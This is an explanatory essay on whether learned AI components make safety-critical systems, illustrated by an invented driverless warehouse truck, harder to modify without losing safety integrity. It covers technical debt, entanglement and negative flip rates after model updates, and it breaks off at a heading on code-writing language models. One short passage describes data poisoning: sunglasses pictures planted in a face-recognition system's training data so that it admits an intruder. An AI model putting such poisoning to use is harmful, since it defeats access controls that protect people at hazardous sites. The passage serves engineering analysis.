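# How adding AI makes a system harder to change without losing its integrity

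## The claim, and what integrity and change mean

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with active protection. A sensor detects a dangerous condition, a controller works out the response, and a brake, valve or switch brings the equipment to a safe state. Engineers built these controllers from electromechanical relays until the 1980s and have increasingly used software since. Some now want to add learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, such as software that finds people in camera images. Safety systems stay in use for years, during which people repair them, update them and move them to new sites. The question is whether a learned component makes those changes harder to make safely.

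The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, has answered that it can. In the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a working group from several industries wrote that introducing AI "will increase the overall level of complexity" of a system. This can then harm the system's integrity, the group added, especially when somebody has to modify it during development or in service. Set out as an argument, the claim runs:

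1. Adding AI makes a system more complex.
2. A more complex system is harder to change without damage.
3. So the system's integrity falls at a change, unless something compensates.

Complexity here means how many parts and dependencies a system has, how strongly they affect one another, and how hard it is to trace the system's behaviour to a specification. The claim includes "unless" because the IET, in the same passage, recommends configuration management, the disciplined control of versions.

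The IET writes that AI "will" add complexity and that complexity "can" harm integrity, but on the following page it writes only that AI "might" add complexity. The working group cites no study for these statements, so the claim is best read as the opinion of experienced practitioners. The safety consultancy Adelard, in its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) for the UK's nuclear regulator, similarly writes that AI brings significant complexity and uncertainty into a system. But Adelard lists the IET's guidance among its references, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be.

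The worry is also older than AI. According to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), many safety engineers objected when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Software was less transparent than relays, its faults could stay hidden for long periods, and it was so easy to alter that an update might introduce new faults. Industry's response included IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. Software now runs safety systems in plants, trains and aircraft. Added complexity alone therefore doesn't settle whether AI makes a system harder to change without losing its integrity. Much depends on whether the methods that made software changes manageable also work for a learned component.

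### An invented warehouse truck

A made-up example helps distinguish the terms. A driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. A camera at the front feeds images to a learned detector, which marks any people in them. When the detector reports a person nearby, the speed controller, which is hand-written software, slows the truck. A laser scanner works independently of the camera, detector and speed controller. It measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and if anything comes too close, the stop function cuts the drive and applies the brakes.

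Stopping is a safety function, an action that the system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. Slowing is one too if the engineers who assessed the truck's risks relied on it. Even if they did not, the detector still affects safety because, as the IET notes, an AI component can increase the number of demands on a safety system. If the detector misses more people, the stop function has to stop the truck more often and from a higher speed.

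### Safety integrity and its targets

Safety integrity is the likelihood that a system performs a safety function correctly when the need arises. IEC 61508 has four grades of it, the safety integrity levels (SILs), and Omron, a maker of automation equipment, describes each level as a range of values. The unit depends on how often the function has to act. For a function that faces at most one demand a year, engineers use the average probability that it fails on demand. For a function that acts more often, or all the time, they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor manufacturer, and itemis, a software company, both publish summaries of the ranges:

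| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The truck's stop function acts many times a day, so the right-hand column applies. At SIL 2, it must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous operation.

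A SIL applies to one safety function, not to the whole system, as itemis notes, so the phrase "a SIL 2 truck" is imprecise. IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for warehouse trucks or any other application. Engineers derive the level from the risk, which depends on how bad the harm could be, how long people spend in the danger zone, and whether they could get out of the way.

### Random and systematic failure

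Failures caused by hardware wear are random. Nobody can predict when a particular brake valve will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of many identical valves and use it in their calculations. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. For example, if a programmer types five metres where the specification calls for eight, every truck with that code reacts too late every time. Lundteigen observes that reliability calculations cannot always include such faults. The functional safety standards therefore also contain rules for avoiding and correcting them.

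A fault in a trained model is systematic. Suppose almost nobody in the detector's training images is crouching, so the detector misses a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped box. It will miss her again if it gets the same image tomorrow, and so will the detector on every other truck that runs the same version. A second copy on the same truck would not help as a backup, because both copies would fail together. The IET lists data quality and completeness as a potentially significant source of systematic failure.

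Adelard accepts that model failures are systematic in principle and still recommends treating them as random in practice, because nobody can list in advance the inputs that will cause them. A little notation shows how both can be right. Let F be the set of images on which the detector fails, and let P(x) be the probability that image x is the next one to arrive. Then:

probability of failure on the next image = the sum of P(x) over every x in F

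The set F stays fixed as long as the model does, which makes the failures systematic. The randomness comes from the order and frequency with which images turn up in the warehouse.

Both F and P in this expression can change. A new version of the model replaces F with a different set, and nobody has a list of the images that were added. New lighting or winter coats alter P, so the failure rate changes even though the model is the same. A failure rate measured last year therefore describes one model in one setting, and it can go out of date when either changes.

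### Security integrity

The IET also uses "integrity" in its computer-security sense. Security integrity means that nobody has altered the data, models, software or settings without authorisation. In the IET's example, a face-recognition system controls entry to a hazardous site. Someone has slipped pictures of sunglasses into its training data, so it admits an intruder who wears a pair.

Either kind of integrity can fail while the other holds. Suppose authorised staff at the truck's manufacturer retrain the detector. They follow the correct procedure and the files match their digital signatures, but the new version misses crouching people whom the old one detected. Security integrity is intact, but safety integrity has dropped. Now suppose a shift supervisor halves the truck's top speed, without authority, because the truck makes colleagues nervous. Safety integrity holds, since the truck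 stops as reliably as before and in a shorter distance, but security integrity has failed because nobody approved the new settings.

The supervisor's case is more serious than it looks because the next person to use the same security gap may raise the speed. This fits the IET's view that nobody can guarantee the safety of an insecure system, and that a secure system may still be unsafe.

### Two ways to lose integrity at a change

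Most obviously, a change can make a system's behaviour worse. The retrained detector that misses crouching people is an example of regression, in which behaviour that was correct before a change is lost after it.

A change can also take away the grounds for relying on a system's behaviour, even when that behaviour stays as good as it was or improves. Adelard stresses that test results apply only to the version that the engineers tested. After retraining a detector, the manufacturer may have extensive evidence about a version that no truck still runs.

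Whether that is a loss of integrity depends on what integrity means. If it is a likelihood, a truck that still stops reliably keeps its integrity whatever the file contains. But the IET explains a SIL as the confidence that a system will perform its safety function, and for rare failures that confidence rests almost entirely on evidence. A fleet of 50 trucks, each running 4,000 hours a year, needs five years to log a million hours, the average time between dangerous failures for a function at the weakest edge of SIL 2. No operator can wait that long to judge an update, so without valid evidence the operator cannot tell whether the update is harmful and has no honest basis for claiming the level.

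Worse behaviour requires a repair to the model, whereas lapsed evidence requires new analysis and tests, which may show that nothing was wrong.

### What counts as a change

A modification is a deliberate change to a system, made during development or after release. An in-service change is any change, deliberate or not, to a system in use or to its surroundings. Some changes are both, such as installing a retrained detector on a truck in use.

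| Kind of change | On the truck |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The manufacturer trains the detector again on a larger set of images |
| Fine-tuning | The manufacturer trains the existing detector further on a few images from one customer's warehouse |
| Replacing the model | A detector of a different design takes over |
| Learning in service | The detector goes on adjusting itself from the images it receives at work |
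| Settings or surrounding software | A technician alters the score above which a detection counts, or the program that shrinks images before they reach the detector |
| A supplier's update | The camera's maker issues new internal software |
| A change in the world | The staff get new uniforms, or the warehouse adds a night shift |

Several of these changes do not alter the model. In *AI and Functional safety*, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) list events that can disrupt an AI component after training and testing, including a new camera with a different resolution and changes to the software that supplies the component's data. The IET adds the example of a maintenance worker downloading a configuration meant for another machine.

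Learning in service is hard to reconcile with established practice. The IET reads conventional standards as requiring engineers to assess the impact of any change and to verify and validate the system again before it returns to use. If a detector alters itself during a shift, engineers have no time to do this before the altered version is in use.

Changes in the world are the easiest to miss because no new version number marks them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. Error rates can rise when the system is used at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Training tends to keep the overall error rate low by allowing more mistakes on rare cases, so errors increase if those cases become common. In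 the notation above, P has moved towards F. Engineers call a gradual shift of this kind drift.

### Why change control works for conventional software

The methods that resolved the doubts of the 1980s depend heavily on tracing. Engineers break each written safety requirement down into increasingly detailed specifications, link each specification to the code that implements it, and record which tests check which requirement. Suppose the truck must slow to half a metre per second when the detector reports a person within six metres. Links connect that requirement to one comparison in the speed controller, and that comparison to its tests. An engineer who wants to change six metres to eight can follow the links, find every other function that uses the same number, and rerun the tests that the change could affect. IEC 61508 requires this kind of impact analysis before a modification.

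Adelard writes that engineers can show relatively easily that a fix to conventional software has not introduced new faults, particularly in parts they did not touch. But the IET acknowledges that, for all but fairly simple programs, no one can test every case or show that no errors remain. Testing only some cases is still useful because conventional code behaves predictably across a known range of inputs, so a result at seven metres is a fair guide to what happens at seven and a half.

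The truck's detector has no such chain of links. According to the National Academies, each component in a conventional design has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Myklebust and colleagues call this an indirect implementation of the specification. No programmer wrote a line of code about crouching people, so an engineer has no line to correct. She can add two thousand pictures of crouching people and retrain the detector, but retraining adjusts numbers that the detector uses for every image, including those of people standing, walking or pushing trolleys. Adelard judges that predicting the effects of such a change is currently infeasible for all but the simplest models, and that new errors are likely to appear along with the improvement. The speed controller is as easy to trace as before. Its tests still show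 that the truck slows when the detector reports a person, but not whether the retrained detector will report one.

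## How a learned component adds complexity

The missing chain of links is one way the detector makes the truck more complex. A learned component can also add dependencies and make a system's parts affect one another more strongly. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known account of how this happens. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for a shortcut that saves time now but adds work later, like interest on a loan, whenever somebody has to change the software. According to Sculley and colleagues, machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others of their own.

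The team worked at Google and wrote from experience of running such systems, with examples such as spam filters and online advertising. They report no experiment, credit "folk wisdom" among their colleagues, and concede that technical debt provides no strict metric. Their account is good evidence that the problems below exist and take experienced engineers considerable effort, but it doesn't show how common or how large those problems are, especially in safety systems.

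### Dependencies that no compiler lists

A programmer can learn most of what the speed controller depends on from the compiler, which has to find every library the code uses before it can build the program. Sculley and colleagues note that such tools are far less common for data. The detector depends on the camera, the program that shrinks the images, the training pictures and the labels people gave them, and no tool lists these automatically.

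Some of these inputs change without notice. Suppose the camera has always produced slightly dark images, and the detector learned from them. The camera's maker then corrects the brightness in an update. The new images look better to people, but the detector was not trained on any like them. Engineers can protect a model by freezing a copy of its inputs until they have vetted the new version, but then they have to maintain several versions, and the frozen one gradually goes out of date.

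Other inputs are barely useful but still dangerous to remove. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that replaces its old product numbers with new ones and, for a while, gives its model both. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model can no longer use them. Engineers can look for such inputs by leaving out one at a time and checking whether accuracy falls.

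Dependencies also grow in the other direction, when people start using a model's output without telling its owners. Sculley and colleagues call these users undeclared consumers. An engineer at the warehouse might notice that the trucks log every detection, and write a program that uses the logs to route trucks away from crowded aisles. The manufacturer, unaware of this, then releases a detector that logs each person once instead of once per image. The new detector may do better in every test the manufacturer runs, but the counts drop, the busiest aisles look empty, and the routing program sends more trucks into them.

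A learned component also adds settings. In a mature system under active development, the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code, and many of them record irregularities, such as an input that was wrong for a few days in September. The truck's simplest setting is the score a detection must exceed to count. A technician chose 0.6 for the old detector, which gave a crouching worker 0.65. A retrained detector might give her 0.55 and still rank people above pallets as reliably as before. If the setting stayed at 0.6, the truck would ignore her.

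Ordinary software has similar problems. Sculley and colleagues take the idea of undeclared consumers from earlier work on conventional code. In their most dramatic example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code paths. A learned component adds more of these familiar dependencies and makes them harder to find.

### Entanglement in numbers

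Entanglement is more specific to machine learning. Sculley and colleagues sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", because adding or removing an input, or altering a training setting, may change the weight the model gives to every other input.

A model small enough to solve by hand shows why. Suppose the truck had a second learned component that estimated its stopping distance. Let x₁ be the contribution of the load and x₂ the contribution of the downhill slope, each measured from its average and scaled to a variance of 1. The true stopping distance, also measured from its average, is:

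y = x₁ + x₂

In this warehouse, the heavy goods happen to travel over a ramp, so heavy loads and steep slopes occur together, with a correlation of 0.8. A model that receives both inputs learns a weight of 1 for each and makes no errors.

The manufacturer now removes the slope sensor to save money and retrains the model on the load alone. The best weight on x₁ is the covariance of y and x₁ divided by the variance of x₁:

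(1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8

The load sensor is the same and so are the physics of braking, but the weight on the load has nearly doubled because the load now stands in for the slope as well. The error that remains is y − 1.8x₁, which equals x₂ − 0.8x₁. Its variance is:

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

Later the warehouse manager rearranges the shelves, and heavy and light loads become equally likely to use the ramp. The correlation falls to 0, so the last term disappears and the error variance rises to 1.64.

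| Situation | Weight on the load | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs, either layout | 1.0 | 0 |
| Load only, old layout | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| Load only, new layout, old weight | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| Load only, new layout, retrained | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Half of the increase from 0.36 to 1.64 is unavoidable, because the load no longer provides any information about the slope. Retraining would remove the other half, which comes from the outdated weight. Some individual errors could hurt people. A light load (x₁ = −1) on a steep slope (x₂ = 1) needs an average stopping distance, but the model predicts one 1.8 units shorter. That combination was rare in the old layout.

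A check on the load sensor would find nothing wrong, because the loads have the same average and spread as before. Only their relation to the slope has changed, and the truck no longer measures the slope.

An engineer who derived the load formula from the physics would have given the load a weight of 1 in both layouts. Her formula would have had an error variance of 1.0 in both, much higher than the learned model's before the move and lower after it. The learned model was more accurate before the move because it used a regularity of the warehouse, so its accuracy depended on that regularity. An image detector can have millions of weights, so no engineer can work out by hand which regularities it uses.

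### Corrections built on an error

Suppose the detector also estimates the distance to each person and always reads 2 metres short. Retraining is slow and expensive, so a programmer changes the speed controller to add 2 metres to every reading. When a person is 6 metres away, the detector reads 4 metres, the controller corrects this to 6, and the truck slows when it should.

A year later, another team corrects the detector, so it now reads 6 metres for a person 6 metres away. The controller still adds 2 metres, so the truck continues at full speed as if she were 8 metres away. It slows only when she is 4 metres away, which at 2 metres per second is one second later than before. The system is now more dangerous, even though the detector is more accurate, because it overestimates her distance by 2 metres.

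Removing the correction without changing the detector would also be a mistake, though a safer one, because the truck would slow for people 8 metres away. Every truck has to receive both changes together. This is a small case of what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

In what Sculley and colleagues call a correction cascade, the correction is itself a learned model. When a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, it trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Someone may later train a third on top of the second. A programmer can search the speed controller for the line that adds 2 metres, but a learned correction has no such line. Sculley and colleagues suggest giving the original model enough information to handle both problems, or accepting the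 extra work of building a separate one.

### Measured cases of entanglement

Two experiments have tested whether improving one learned component can make a system worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) used a system like one a self-driving car might contain. One model estimates depth from a pair of cameras, hand-written code turns the estimates into a cloud of points, and two more models use the points and the images to find cars and pedestrians. The team replaced the depth model with a better one, which lowered the average depth error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the car and pedestrian models so that neither would receive unfamiliar inputs.

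The car detector still got worse, with its average precision falling from 39.9 to 38.8 in one design and from 33.6 to 32.8 in a second. Average precision is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. For pedestrians, the first design's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The second design's score stayed at 43 when the team scored its boxes in three dimensions, but fell from 50.5 to 48.3 when they scored the same scenes from above.

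Wu and colleagues found two probable causes for the losses. The depth models infer distance from how far an object shifts between the images from two cameras, and distant objects hardly shift. The team had trained the old model to get the depth right, which favours distant objects, and the new one to get the shift right, which favours near ones. Most cars in the data were far away, so the car detector did worse with the new model. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but the training data also included distant pedestrians, whose points had become noisier. That noise seems to have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the team left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new model raised the first design's score from 30.5 to 34.2.

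The experiment used one dataset and one pair of depth models, so it shows that the effect can occur in a realistic system but not how often it does. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better model often improves the models that depend on it. Encouragingly, they found a remedy for the pedestrian detector, but they needed further experiments to find it, because a list of the connections between the models would not have revealed it.

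In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues studied a Microsoft system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into candidate sentences, and a reranker picks the best one. The team paid people online to correct one component's output at a time, which simulated a nearly perfect version of that component, and then had people judge the captions for 1,000 images.

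| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
| The detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
| All the detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's sentences | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not the objects were also correct. These drops of about one point could be chance, but individual cases show how they can happen. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After the computer was removed from the list, the language model had to make a sentence from the remaining words. It rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person.

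The larger figures are more reassuring, since most corrections helped and correcting everything helped most. But the system's designers misjudged what a change would do, even though they knew the system well. They expected the detector to be the best place to start, and the reranker was better.

### Complex interaction and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished complex interactions from tight coupling, two properties that people often conflate when they call a system complex. Complex interactions are sequences of events that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so trouble in one part quickly reaches another and leaves no time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in ways that are fairly easy to follow. Universities have many unexpected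 interactions, which people usually have time to sort out. A nuclear power plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that such systems will sometimes have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers all add complex interactions. Whether they also add tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, depends on what engineers connect the model to. If the truck's detector only drew boxes on a supervisor's screen, it would be just as entangled, but the supervisor would have time to notice a mistake. On the real truck, the coupling is tight because the speed controller acts on each detection immediately. The laser scanner loosens the coupling, since the stop function works even if the detector misses everyone.

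Engineers cannot easily disentangle a trained detector, but they can decide how quickly its errors reach the brakes and what checks come in between. After warning about complexity, the IET likewise recommends systems engineering, which looks at how the parts of a system work together.

### Finding which part is at fault

The captioning system also shows how a learned component can prevent engineers from tracing an error even when they can inspect what passes between the parts. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had proposed the word with a middling score of 0.57. The language model then built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that no one can separate the three contributions to the mistake. In conventional software, an engineer would hope to find a component that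 broke its specification. Here each component did its job somewhat badly, and its specification set no limit on how badly it could perform.

Experiments can partly replace the missing links. The complete set of corrections for 1,000 images cost the team $1,850, which is cheap for a commercial product. But the method works only if the components are separate and people can understand what passes between them. It suits components that exchange lists of words and sentences, but not the layers of a single neural network, which pass only numbers to each other.

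Repeating the training does not reliably reproduce the old model either. Sculley and colleagues list several reasons, including randomness in the algorithm, the order in which parallel computers finish their work, and the starting values of the weights. An engineer who retrains the detector on the same pictures plus two thousand new ones may therefore see differences that the new pictures did not cause.

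Better documentation would help with only some of this. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers need machine learning exactly when they cannot write the desired behaviour as rules without relying on data. If somebody could specify what a person looks like in every image, the truck would not need a learned detector. The IET's *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety* recommends a detailed specification of safety requirements at the concept stage, but notes that this is difficult because an AI system's performance is so hard to analyse.

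### Whether complexity leads to defects

Extra complexity matters mainly if it makes a system more likely to go wrong. *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) compared the code of five Microsoft systems with the defects found after release. The parts that failed more often also scored higher on measures of code complexity. However, no single set of measures predicted failures best in all five systems.

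The amount of recent change in a component also helps predict its defects. *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2004) examined churn, the quantity of code that programmers add, delete or alter, in Windows Server 2003. Churn predicted defects well when measured relative to other quantities, such as the size of the component, but poorly as a raw amount. A set of these relative measures distinguished fault-prone program files from the rest with 89% accuracy.

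These results support an association between complexity and errors in conventional software, strong enough to help a team decide where to test. They are weaker evidence that complexity causes errors. Long components tend to score as complex, and they also have more lines where mistakes can occur. Difficult tasks may also produce both complicated code and more errors, in which case simplifying the code would remove only some of the errors.

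It is also uncertain how far the association extends to learned components. Common measures of code complexity count features such as branches and calls between functions. The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive, so the truck's detector might score as simpler than its speed controller. The churn result seems more relevant, because retraining can alter every weight in the model, which is about as much relative change as a component can undergo. But that result comes from a study of changed lines of code in Windows, so it can't be used to predict how many faults to expect from a changed weight.

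### Technical debt in machine-learning projects

Researchers have tried to measure technical debt by counting the comments in which programmers admit to it, such as a note that some code is a temporary fix. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia et al., 2023) compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 other projects, all written in Python. The median share of comments that admitted debt was twice as high in the machine-learning projects. These projects were also younger and had fewer contributors, and their programmers changed more code at a time, so machine learning is not the only possible explanation.

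The gap has since shrunk. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison with 159 projects of each kind and added 159 projects built around large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Comments admitting debt made up 4.10% of all comments in machine-learning projects, 3.95% in language-model projects and 3.23% in the others. The machine-learning rate is only 1.27 times the rate in the others, which is a small effect by the convention the paper uses.

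Even that gap is uncertain. The team used software to find the comments, and when they read a sample of 377 from the language-model projects, 44% contained no admission of debt. The comparison still holds if the software was wrong equally often for every kind of project. But if it was wrong 44% of the time for machine-learning projects and only 29% of the time for conventional ones, the difference would disappear.

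Comments in the language-model projects show that some programmers had written workarounds for features missing from other companies' models, and that others were waiting for an outside library to change before they could tidy their own code. These projects depend on their suppliers much as the truck's manufacturer depends on the maker of its camera. Selvanayagam and colleagues also found that debt was more common in the code for deploying and monitoring models than in the code for evaluating them.

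Code comments can reveal only some of the debt that Sculley and colleagues describe. For example, programmers do not comment on individual weights to record that they depend on where the heavy goods are. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) summarises a review by Bogner and colleagues, which drew on 21 studies and identified four new types of debt in AI systems: data, model, configuration and ethics debt. Counting programmers' comments will miss much of this debt. The modest difference between the two kinds of project is therefore compatible with a larger difference in complexity, but is not evidence of one.

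### When a model replaces hand-written rules

A learned component may not add complexity overall, because it sometimes replaces a great many hand-written rules, which can be complicated too. Google Translate is the best-known case. Until 2016 it assembled translations phrase by phrase, using many separate steps. Google then began to replace this system with a neural network, and Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there, later said that about 500 lines of code had replaced some 500,000.

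The figures are round and come from the company, but a reduction of roughly that size is still a real simplification. Programmers no longer have to maintain the removed code or understand how its steps interact, and a new programmer can read 500 lines in an afternoon. The old system combined hand-written rules with statistics from translated texts. Google replaced it with a system that has fewer parts, which is the opposite of what the IET warns about.

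But the count of 500 lines leaves out the large machine-learning library that the code calls. It also leaves out the weights, which training creates from a huge collection of texts and without which the code can't translate anything. An engineer who wanted to correct one bad phrase in the old system could look for the entry that produced it. The neural network has no such entry, just as the truck's detector has no line of code about crouching people. Much of the complexity has moved from readable code into data and weights that programmers mostly cannot read.

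A model also needs new code around it. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. This estimate shows why the length of the model's own code is a poor guide to the work involved. It doesn't measure how much code learning must add, because some of the glue code would exist in any system that handles a lot of data, and Sculley and colleagues regard too much of it as bad design.

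Merging components has a similar mixed effect, because it leaves fewer connections between components but also fewer places to look for a fault. If one model did all the work of the captioning system, there would be no separate detector whose corrected output could confuse a language model. But engineers would also lose the intermediate list of words, which lets them trace the blender to the detector.

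The detector's effect on the truck's complexity depends on what it replaces. Suppose an earlier truck found people with thousands of hand-written rules about outlines, colours and movement, which interacted in ways no programmer fully understood. Replacing those rules with a learned detector might reduce the number of dependencies but make each error harder to trace, so whether the truck became more complex overall would be a matter of judgement. If the earlier truck had only a laser scanner and a stop function, the new camera, detector, training data and settings replace nothing, so all their dependencies are additions and the first premise holds.

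## Why an updated model fails where the old one succeeded

The manufacturer will want to improve the truck's detector, and the improved version will almost certainly miss some people whom the old one found. *Positive-Congruent Training*, by Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon (2020), names and measures such losses. It calls a test case a negative flip if the old model gets it right and the new model gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the new model corrects the old model's mistake.

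### Counting flips

The negative flip rate (NFR) is the share of all test cases that are negative flips:

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(new answer to case i is wrong and old answer to case i is right)

N is the number of test cases, the sum runs over all of them, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Swapping "wrong" and "right" gives the positive flip rate (PFR).

Suppose the truck's manufacturer has 10,000 test images with a person in each. The old detector finds 9,500 of these people and the new one finds 9,650. Every image belongs in one of four cells:

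| | New detector finds the person | New detector misses the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector finds the person | 9,370 | 130 | 9,500 |
| Old detector misses the person | 280 | 220 | 500 |
| Total | 9,650 | 350 | 10,000 |

The old detector's accuracy is the share of images that both detectors get right plus the NFR. The new detector's accuracy is the same share plus the PFR. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part:

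change in accuracy = PFR − NFR

For the truck, this is 2.8% − 1.3%, or 1.5 percentage points.

The two accuracy figures alone show very little about the flips. An increase from 9,500 to 9,650 could come from 150 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 500 positive and 350 negative. In the second case, the old detector would have been right on every image the new one misses. To count the flips, the manufacturer has to run both versions on the same images and compare the results image by image. This takes some computing time but no new labels.

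The test set includes 200 images of crouching people. The old detector found 190 of these people, but the new one finds only 130, with 70 negative flips and 10 positive ones. The miss rate for crouching people has risen from 5% to 35%. Because these images make up only 2% of the test set, the additional misses lower overall accuracy by 0.6 points, which is more than offset by a gain of 2.1 points from the other images. The manufacturer could truthfully announce that the new detector misses 30% fewer people overall.

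### Why retraining moves the errors

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually until the model fits its training pictures. Many sets of weights fit about equally well, and the random start helps determine which set the training reaches. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting weights. Both copies got 78.3% of the test photographs right, but they disagreed on 10.4% of all the test photographs. If each copy was right on about half of the disagreements, replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the photographs and leave the accuracy unchanged.

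In a simplified version of the warehouse, suppose every training run produces a detector that finds the same 9,000 of the 10,000 people. The other 1,000 are borderline cases, perhaps half hidden behind a shelf, and each run has an even chance of finding each one. Every detector then finds about 9,500 people. But the chance that one run finds a given borderline person and the next misses her is 0.5 × 0.5, so about 250 images are negative flips and another 250 are positive flips. More generally, if the runs are independent and p is the probability that a run gets a given image right, the expected NFR is the average of p(1 − p) over all the images. It is zero only if every run gets the same images right.

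The flips can be concentrated in one kind of case. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described a problem they named underspecification: the training data and test score do not determine which of many possible models the training will produce. They trained models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models scored almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their scores varied more under unfamiliar conditions, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

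Two detectors trained with the same recipe could both find 95% of the people in the manufacturer's test, even though one does badly in dim light and the other with people carrying boxes. If the test set has no dim images, the results will not show that one detector misses people in dim light whom the other finds.

If each of the 80 flips among the crouching people had been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability of 70 or more negative flips would have been less than one in a billion. So the new detector is worse with crouching people. But an unlucky seed may still be the cause, because a seed can affect how a model handles a whole group of images. If somebody notices the problem, retraining with a different seed might remove it.

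Most real updates also change the training data or the model's design, which causes more flips. Training several detectors with different seeds on each dataset would help separate these flips from those due to chance, but it would take several times as much computation.

### Regression and forgetting

A model can also lose old abilities through catastrophic forgetting, which happens when it trains on new material without the old. If the manufacturer trained the detector further using only pictures from a cold store, the detector might become worse at recognising people without thick coats. Keeping the old pictures in the training set largely prevents this forgetting, but it does not prevent negative flips.

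*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a language model that sorts requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories. The old version was trained on 1,000 requests, and the new version on the same requests plus 500 more. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4%, yet 3.3% of the 4,000 test requests, or about 130, were negative flips, meaning that the old version classified them correctly and the new one did not. The negative flip rates were similar for questions to a bank (3.0%) and news articles (3.4%).

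An average over old cases would show no forgetting in the voice assistant, because accuracy went up. Engineers who watch only for a fall in average accuracy will miss this kind of regression.

### Flip rates for images and text

The early measurements come from public tests. Yan and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Xie, Lai and colleagues did the same for text in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), using BERT, a 2018 language model, on tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

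| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images: same model, new random start | −0.05 | 6.44% |
| Images: larger model | +4.39 | 4.89% |
| Images: twice as many training pictures | +4.93 | 3.98% |
| Images: categories increased from 500 to 1,000 | −4.35 | 8.05% |
| Question pairs: same model, new random seed | −0.20 | 2.32% |
| Question pairs: larger model | +0.35 | 2.82% |

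For the question pairs, the larger model produced about eight times as many negative flips as you would expect from its gain in accuracy. Even when Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, the 2012 model that made neural networks popular for images, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the photographs were negative flips.

Some of the text tasks are small. Changing only the seed caused negative flips on 4.17% of a paraphrase test, but that test has only about 400 examples, so this is about 17 sentence pairs. None of the tasks concerned safety, and a detector that misses 5% of people has a lower maximum rate of negative flips than a classifier that mislabels 30% of photographs. These rates therefore don't predict what would happen on the truck. The more useful finding is that negative flips occurred in every update that either team measured, including those in which nobody intended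 to change anything.

### Language models that write code

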